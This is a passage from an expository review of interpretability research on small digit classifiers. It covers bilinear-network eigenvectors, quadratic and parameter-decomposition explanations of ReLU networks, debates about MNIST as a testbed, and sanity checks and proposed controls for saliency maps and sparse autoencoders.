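For example, a layer of two units could read an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The first unit computes x₁(x₁ − 2x₂), the second computes x₂², and the score is their sum.

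| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The score is 1 when exactly one pixel has ink, but neither unit computes this alone. The interaction matrix Q has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1). Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, only the sum of the two off-diagonal weights matters. Splitting that sum evenly gives the symmetric part of the matrix, ½(Q + Qᵀ), with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

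A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, λ. With eigenvectors of length 1, the score becomes

z = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

In the example, the eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 has an eigenvalue of 2 and the eigenvector (1, 1)/√2 has an eigenvalue of 0. The score is therefore (x₁ − x₂)², a single comparison between the two pixels. One hidden unit with w = v = (1, −1) would compute the same function. The eigenvectors would stay the same, because they depend only on the function and not on which hidden units compute it.

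Each eigenvector is a picture with positive and negative areas. For a real image, the eigenvector's term is large if the ink falls mostly on areas of one sign, and small if ink on positive and negative areas cancels out. The term is evidence for the digit if the eigenvalue is positive and against it if the eigenvalue is negative. These pictures are the same for every input, unlike the effective pictures of a ReLU network.

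### What the eigenvectors look like

In networks trained on MNIST, only a few eigenvalues are far from zero. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues found that the two largest positive eigenvalues belong to patterns for the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two belong to patterns for the bottom of the digit. One pattern with a negative eigenvalue detects an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke. Other digits, such as 6, have patterns that resemble the whole digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the main patterns detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

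These networks therefore have both templates and parts of digits, whereas Anthropic's dictionaries for ReLU networks showed only templates. The methods differ too much to tell whether the networks also differ.

A small number of patterns is enough for nearly all of the accuracy. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reports that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit, in a network with up to 300 for each, reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Networks of this kind classified about 98% of validation images correctly. A hundred patterns therefore account for most of the performance of a classifier that is much more accurate than a linear one, which has only ten patterns.

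Training the same network again gives similar patterns. The most important eigenvectors of two runs have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher values in larger networks. Two random directions among 784 pixels would usually have a similarity of a few hundredths, though unrelated smooth patterns would be somewhat more similar by chance. Between a network with 30 dimensions and one with 300, the most important eigenvectors still have similarities of 0.5 to 0.6.

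The patterns can also explain individual predictions. For one badly drawn 5, the positive evidence for 5, 6 and 8 was about equal. The network classified it correctly because the negative patterns counted much less against 5 than against 6 or 8. The network mistook a 2 for a 7 because the top stroke was fairly straight and the slanted stroke fairly upright, which matched the main pattern for 7 better than those for 2.

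To test whether the patterns affect predictions, Pearce and colleagues used them to design masks that push the network towards classifying images as a chosen digit. They built the masks from the weights without running the network. Adding a mask to the test images reduced accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled.

### Noise and other changes to the training images

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where ink is rare. Pearce and colleagues saw this as overfitting. To confirm that it matters, they built a mask that changed only pixels with ink in less than 1% of images, and this mask also caused misclassifications.

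Adding random noise to the training images removed these edge weights and made the patterns look more like pen strokes. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise to the input of every layer also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in the main text of the later paper that more noise leaves fewer of them, but the measurements in their appendix show an increase, whereas weight decay reduced the number.

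Training on shifted digits made the patterns smoother, and large shifts produced several copies of the same pattern in different places. Training on rotated digits made the patterns broader. Neither removed the overfitting at the edges, which is some evidence that more varied images are not enough to produce readable features. But a network with one bilinear layer cannot reuse a stroke detector at different positions, so a deeper network or a CNN might benefit more from such variety.

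### Where the eigenvectors are harder to read

An eigenvector can be polysemantic because its term is squared, which lets its positive and negative areas detect different things. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, one eigenvector for the digit 1 matches 1s with one slant in its positive area and 1s with another slant in its negative area. A digit's eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, which can split a feature between several of them.

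Some eigenvectors are misleading unless they are read together. The images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line across the middle, which probably cancels the positive eigenvector's effect for 4s.

Adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices could change every eigenvector without changing any prediction, and the linear classifier's ten pictures have the same ambiguity. A safer way to compare two digits would be to find the eigenvectors of the difference between their matrices. These eigenvectors may not look like the patterns for either digit.

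Adding layers also makes the analysis harder. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first, so 300 dimensions can give up to 90,000 first-layer patterns per digit. In practice, one positive and one negative second-layer eigenvalue usually stand out. For the digit 6, the positive one has first-layer patterns with the sharp lines of a real 6, while the patterns for the negative one include vague 6-like shapes that count against the digit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that this helps the network reject digits that only resemble a 6.

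### Casper's rule in one eigenvector

Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a version of Casper's task. They computed the eigenvectors of the difference between the two output scores, and only one had a large eigenvalue. That eigenvector showed the target 1, with the surrounding area in the opposite sign. Two weaker eigenvectors sharpened the boundary between the classes by fitting details of the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

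They point out that they needed neither the data set nor the hint to read this from the weights. But Casper's task suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule puts an image in class 1 when s is far from the middle of a band, in either direction. The middle of their band is about −12,534 and half its width is about 4,772, so the same rule is

(s + 12,534)² > 4,772²

This rule is one squared term and a threshold, which a single eigenvector and a bias can provide. The threshold explains why biases helped this network but not the ordinary digit classifiers. The result shows that the method can recover a rule of this form, but not that it would find an equally simple one for ten digits.

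The method also doesn't work on Casper's original CNN. Pearce and colleagues had to train a new network with a different architecture, which may have learned the rule differently. Later work has a similar limitation. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) uses a different activation function, but one designed to keep the bilinear structure. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it finds patterns similar to the bilinear ones, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 for the most important patterns.

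*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to several layers and finds a few important directions in a network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use related networks to measure from the weights alone whether two networks compute the same function. Their measure can detect that a network has learned to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, even without an image that contains the diamond. They think ordinary networks probably do not allow a measure with all the same advantages.

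### The neuron as a unit

Both cases suggest that a neuron can be the wrong unit for understanding even a simple network. In the two-pixel example, the network computed a comparison that neither hidden unit computed. In Casper's CNN, many neurons were interpretable, but explaining the network required sorting them into two groups and finding the two directions in which the layer's activations varied. Someone studying one neuron at a time could have described dozens of similar 1s without noticing that the network had only two kinds of detector.

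This limits what we can conclude from Olah's ranking. An MNIST network with one hidden layer may have neurons that nobody can describe and still compute something that a few dozen pictures can explain. The bilinear networks are small, learn from ordinary digits, and are about as accurate as a good MLP, so neither small size nor the data set rules out a useful explanation. But the success of these explanations could depend on the bilinear architecture, because a ReLU network might solve the same task in a way that takes many more pictures to explain.

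### Explaining an ordinary ReLU classifier

Anthropic's team wrote in 2024 that no full account of an MNIST network existed, and nobody appears to have published one since for an ordinary ReLU classifier. It is also unclear what would count as a full account. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

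*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) may come closest to recovering a digit classifier's function. Belrose and Rigg trained an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs on MNIST, then approximated its outputs with the best-fitting quadratic function of the pixels. Such a function has an interaction matrix for each digit, whose eigenvectors can be displayed like those of a bilinear network. The quadratic approximations explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. For the digit 3, both the linear part and the top eigenvector came to resemble a 3 during training, before overfitting added visual artefacts.

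Belrose and Rigg measured this on artificial digits. They computed the mean and covariance of each class's images, then drew new images from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. People find the new images hard to distinguish from real digits, but the images lack any structure that the mean and covariance do not capture.

The 95% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a ReLU is often close to a quadratic function. If a neuron's value before the ReLU follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best linear function explains 73% of the variance in its output and the best quadratic explains 97%, whatever the neuron detects. For a neuron that is active on only about 2% of inputs, the best quadratic explains about a third of the variance. The approximation could therefore miss a neuron for a rare template, such as a 7 with a bar, even though the overall match is very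 good.

There is better evidence that the linear part of the approximation affects the network's predictions. Belrose and Rigg removed the ten directions in pixel space that the linear approximation uses from the test images. Removing four of them brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it almost to chance, although people could still read the digits. For each digit, the quadratic approximation has 307,720 coefficients for pairs of pixels, or about three million for all ten digits. An MLP with 300 hidden units has only 238,510 parameters, so the approximation is useful as an explanation only if a few eigenvectors capture most of it.

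Another approach decomposes the network's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, θ, and writes it as a sum of components of the same length:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original network's parameters, θ, and only a few are needed for any one input. In a digit classifier, one component might contain all the weights used to recognise a loop, even if those weights are spread over many neurons. Splitting the network into its neurons also gives components that add up to θ, but a typical image may need a large share of them.

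The first version of this parameter decomposition method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) developed a more robust version and tested it on toy models with known mechanisms. It uses simpler components and learns which of them matter for each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the method to language models. A small MNIST network would be a good intermediate case because it is much less artificial than a toy model and much smaller than a language model.

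### Language models that read and write weights

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether a large language model could interpret small CNNs directly from their weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Some of the CNNs classified KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, with about 98% accuracy, but Claude mistook the dataset for MNIST.

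Another test suggests why. Ahmed reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicle classes were in unusual positions. The model grouped the outputs correctly but named them according to the standard order, so it misidentified every class pair it interpreted. It could find structure in the weights, but it relied on familiar data sets to interpret it.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tried the reverse by asking GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a digit classifier without training or access to the images. *Zoom In* similarly describes a curve detector with weights set by hand. GPT-6 Astra had already written a network that played Breakout well. Only 815 of that network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and two language models separately translated it into Python code that made the same move as the network in all 49,189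 game states tested.

For digits, Astra designed a first layer that detects ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and a second layer that compares these with several ways of drawing each digit. This is close to how a person might expect a digit classifier to work. The results were much worse than those of training:

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
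| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same architecture as Astra's, trained on the images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks recognised 74% to 86% of 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of 9s. A design based on strokes and loops is therefore not enough to classify digits well, at least without details of how people write them. Astra had no data to learn those details from, so the low accuracy is not evidence that trained networks don't use strokes and loops. A fairer test would have a model or a person study a trained network, write new weights based on their explanation of it, and measure how much of the 96.7% those weights recover.

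## Using small classifiers to test interpretability methods

Researchers often test a new interpretability method on MNIST first, because the networks are small and train in seconds. But if digit classifiers are less readable than larger networks, the results are hard to interpret. A method could fail on MNIST yet work on a network with cleaner features, or it could succeed on MNIST only by detecting which images look alike.

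### Arguments for testing on digits

*Omniscaling to MNIST*, a forum post by an AI safety researcher, argues that an idea that fails on MNIST is probably not a good one. The reasoning is that future AI systems may look quite unlike today's, so a method that will work on them should work at every scale, including on MNIST. The post includes code that trains 256 digit classifiers for ten epochs each in 15 seconds on a single GPU, which makes it quick to check a finding across many random seeds.

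The author's colleagues used MNIST this way in a project on unlearning, which tries to make a network lose some of its knowledge. They fine-tuned a classifier until its outputs almost matched those of a network that had never trained on the digits 2 to 9. The fine-tuned classifier then relearned those digits much more easily than the other network could learn them. Its weights still held the knowledge, although its outputs didn't reveal it. Essentially the same thing later happened with language models.

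A researcher can also replace the digit labels with a planted rule, as Casper did in his challenge, and so know what the network was supposed to learn. *Pando* (2026) applies this idea to language models by fine-tuning them to follow decision trees, then tests whether interpretability tools help someone predict the models' decisions on new inputs. The paper acknowledges that planted rules are unrealistic, but argues that a method that struggles in such a favourable setting is unlikely to work in a real audit. Casper has also co-developed a benchmark in which tools have to find hidden triggers, or Trojans, which he discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2023).

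Small networks also allow more thorough checks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and check whether only one met the usual criteria. A digit classifier is already too big for that, since a layer of 64 neurons has about 18 billion billion subsets, but a researcher can still look at every weight.

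### Arguments against

A common complaint is that MNIST is too easy. *Deep Learning scale* (2022) reports 94% accuracy for a linear classifier and over 99% for both MLPs and CNNs, so MNIST hardly distinguishes MLPs from CNNs. The linear classifier's high accuracy is the bigger problem for interpretability, because it means that most images an MLP gets right don't need a hidden layer. An explanation can therefore predict the network's classifications well while missing everything the hidden layer adds.

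A reply to *Omniscaling to MNIST* similarly argues that MNIST models are "often not doing any interesting cognition". Its author expects an MNIST filter to reject many good ideas that only start to work on harder tasks, and to pass methods that work only on very easy data. A later comment suggests using Fashion-MNIST or small versions of ImageNet instead. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* offers another substitute, a synthetic dataset with only 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each.

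The post's author accepts some of this. Language models work well partly because natural language is sparse, discrete and diverse. MNIST lacks that structure, so a method that relies on it could fail on digits and still be a good method. The author also warns against presenting MNIST results as even preliminary evidence without a plausible argument that the method would work on real systems.

Casper objects to toy problems more generally. Commenting as scasper, he blames a lot of unproductive work on a failure to see that explaining a network means writing a program that does the same thing. That is very hard in general, and researchers avoid the difficulty by choosing tasks whose program they can guess. Defenders of toy problems usually reply that such problems have often led to theories that solved real ones in other sciences. Casper doesn't dispute that, but he thinks the work should produce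 competitive tools at some point.

This objection applies less to ordinary digit classification than to most toy tasks, because nobody can write a short program that recognises a 5. It still applies to tasks with planted rules, unless someone keeps the rule secret from the people testing the method.

Nanda's advice has also moved away from small image models. Early on, he guessed that extra effort should go into language models, though he thought any progress on reverse-engineering networks was useful. He later described his team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to measurable tasks on today's models in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

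The lack of an agreed list of features is the hardest problem to avoid. Anthropic had nothing to check its templates against. *AlgZoo*, from the alignment research organisation ARC, avoids this by using exact tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC asks for an explanation good enough to estimate a model's accuracy from its structure, without running it on samples. Doing the same for a digit classifier would also require a mathematical description of handwriting.

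### When failure on digits misleads

Sparse autoencoders might well have failed the omniscaling filter. Anthropic got unclear results on MNIST and moved to language models, where the method did better. In an eight-layer model, it found entries for Hebrew, email spam and descriptions of conflict between people. In models with billions of parameters, it found entries that respond to one concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. These examples were selected, but they are much richer than a set of digit templates.

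The data may explain the difference. Text contains a huge number of rare concepts, which suits an SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that this may not hold for board games, where a useful concept like a knight fork may not be rare. Pen strokes are probably not rare in images of digits.

The MNIST results were a poor guide to whether SAEs would find anything interesting in language models, but they did show how hard it would be to confirm the findings. Anthropic also found readable dictionary entries in its work on language models, but it lacked clear evidence that these were the network's real features or that it had found all of those features.

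*Omniscaling to MNIST* also describes how a thought experiment about MNIST led its author, in 2022, to reject the project of explaining networks completely by reverse-engineering their operations. A small MLP might classify digits accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying, and the same could be true of a language model. Nanda's change of direction suggests that the decision may have been sensible. But the argument shows only that a network could lack a readable algorithm, and the bilinear digit classifiers turned out to have a fairly readable one.

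*Pando* argues that failure in an easy setting counts against a method, but this holds only if the setting is easy for that particular method. MNIST is easy to classify, but a classifier trained on it may still be hard to interpret with an SAE. Before rejecting a method because it failed on MNIST, a researcher should check that the classifier contains the kind of structure the method is designed to find. The surest way is to build that structure into the classifier deliberately.

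### Convincing pictures from networks that have learned nothing

It is a mistake to trust an interpretability method just because its pictures make sense. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests methods that colour each pixel of an image by its apparent importance to the network's prediction. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in successive layers from the output down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives much the same map for either of these networks as for the normally trained one, the map can't be showing what the network learned about its classes.

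The test with random weights covered Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, as well as MLPs and CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The test with shuffled labels used only the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. On MNIST, the normally trained CNN was 99.2% accurate, and the MLP, with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, was 98.7% accurate. Both networks are far wider than the ones Anthropic studied.

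| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes, so it passes |
| GradCAM | Channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes, so it passes |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values removed at each ReLU | Almost no change with random weights, so it fails |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
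| Integrated gradients | A similar product, with the gradient averaged between a blank image and the real one | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

MNIST makes the last two methods especially misleading. Multiplying by the pixel's value gives zero wherever the image is blank, so the map has the shape of the digit whatever the gradient is. Suppose 80% of the pixels are blank and two networks have unrelated gradients on the rest. If we rank the pixels by absolute value, the two maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both are zero at the blank pixels. If we keep the signs, the correlation is about zero.

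Adebayo and colleagues measured the same contrast. As soon as they randomised the top layers, the signed correlation fell to about zero, but the maps still looked much like the originals. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a gradient-times-input map that still contains a clear 3, even though the MNIST network was fitted to randomised data.

The gradient map of an untrained CNN can also show edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes near an edge, so the gradient changes there too. The resulting map outlines the object, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the network recognises the object by its outline.

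Researchers also have to choose how to randomise the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results depend on the randomisation technique, which is a reason to try several.

These tests cover maps of single images, but methods for finding features can fail in the same way. For example, Hobbhahn's data dimensionality curve looked almost the same before and after training.

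### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each trained model and of several randomised versions. One version had the model's weights from before training. Others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of every input word, which leaves nothing for an SAE to find.

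To score an SAE entry, the researchers had a language model describe the text that activates it, then use that description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the entry. In the largest models, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained networks, while the control scored close to chance.

In the random networks, though, an entry usually responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores did not reflect this difference because a description like "the word *river*" is very easy to check. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average score does not show that SAEs have found something the network learned. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks.

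Testing only small models would have missed most of this problem. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that the scores also separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Researchers can also randomise the SAE instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest on activations from ordinary language models. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on producing interpretable entries (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which is enough for a direction to reach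 a cosine of 0.6 with a feature initially perpendicular to it.

Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss. They combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these three found only three features. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the fourth type found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. A negative result from one type of SAE is therefore weak evidence that a network has no features to find.

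Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test on digit classifiers. Anthropic's best evidence that its templates were real was that an entry for 0s, for example, raised the score for 0. That check would be meaningless in an untrained MLP because its output weights are random. One could keep the random hidden layer and train only the output layer, but if the SAE then found templates with matching effects on the output, those effects would be weak evidence of what an ordinary network's hidden layer had learned.

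### A better test

A test of whether an SAE can find the features that a digit classifier uses should include at least one feature that the researcher added to the images. For example, one could stamp a small mark in the corner of half the images and swap the labels of 4s and 9s in those images. In a linear classifier, the mark can only add a constant to each score. It cannot reverse how the classifier separates 4s from 9s, so the classifier should get at most about three quarters of these digits right. A network that does much better must be combining the mark with the shape of the digit.

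Ten digits form 45 pairs, so a researcher can add more marks, each swapping a different pair, until the marks outnumber the neurons in a 16-neuron layer. The researcher can also make the marks rare or common to test the theory that rare features share neurons and common ones do not.

The next step is to train, for example, 20 networks at each of five widths between 16 and 512 neurons. If the share of marks that the SAE finds varies by about 10 percentage points between seeds, the average over 20 networks has a standard error of about 2 points. With one network per width, chance could easily produce an apparent effect of width. Jermyn's results are a reason to repeat some of these runs with different learning rates and starting biases.

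A linear classifier trained on the original labels is a useful reference point for judging SAEs on ordinary digits. Researchers often score an SAE by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from setting the layer to zero. With the layer set to zero, a digit classifier gives the same answer for every image and gets about 10% right. By this measure, Foote's standard SAE keeps 98% of the network's performance, but its reconstruction loses most of the hidden layer's advantage over a linear classifier.

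The researcher should then run the same SAE on networks that have not learned the task: one with fresh initial weights, one with random weights of the same size as the trained ones, and one trained on shuffled labels. Both kinds of random weights are useful because Heap and colleagues found that matching the trained sizes gave results closer to those of the trained model. An SAE may well find an entry for a mark even in an untrained network, since the mark is in the pixels, so the researcher should measure how much more often it finds one in the network that learned the task.

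Random directions in the trained layer provide another baseline. They should vary in the same way as the layer's activations, because otherwise most of them would point where the activations hardly vary. Korznikov and colleagues used this option for some of their random SAEs. People judging whether the images for a direction have something in common should not know which directions came from the SAE.

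Finally, the researcher should intervene on the proposed features. Removing the entry for the mark from the hidden layer should make the network classify a marked 4 as a 4 again, without changing how it classifies unmarked digits. Removing a random direction that changes the activations by the same amount should not have the same effect. Passing this test would show that the SAE can find a small, separate mark, which is easier than finding strokes that overlap and vary continuously. Failing it would be a serious problem for the SAE, at least in a network that has clearly learned the swap.

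Published studies of digit classifiers meet some of these conditions:

| Study | Several widths and seeds | Planted rule | Random directions | Untrained network | Interventions on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy's team | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues | No | No, but shuffled labels | No | Yes | No |
| Hobbhahn, on data dimensionality | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
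| Anthropic | Widths | No | No | No | No |
| Heimersheim and Hobbhahn | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pearce and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Shuffled masks | No | Yes |

"No" means that the published description does not mention it. Bereska and colleagues also checked their count of features against known ones, but in toy models rather than digit classifiers. Pearce and colleagues come closest to the full design, although their method needs a bilinear network. None of the six seems to measure how much of its explanation goes beyond what a linear classifier already does.
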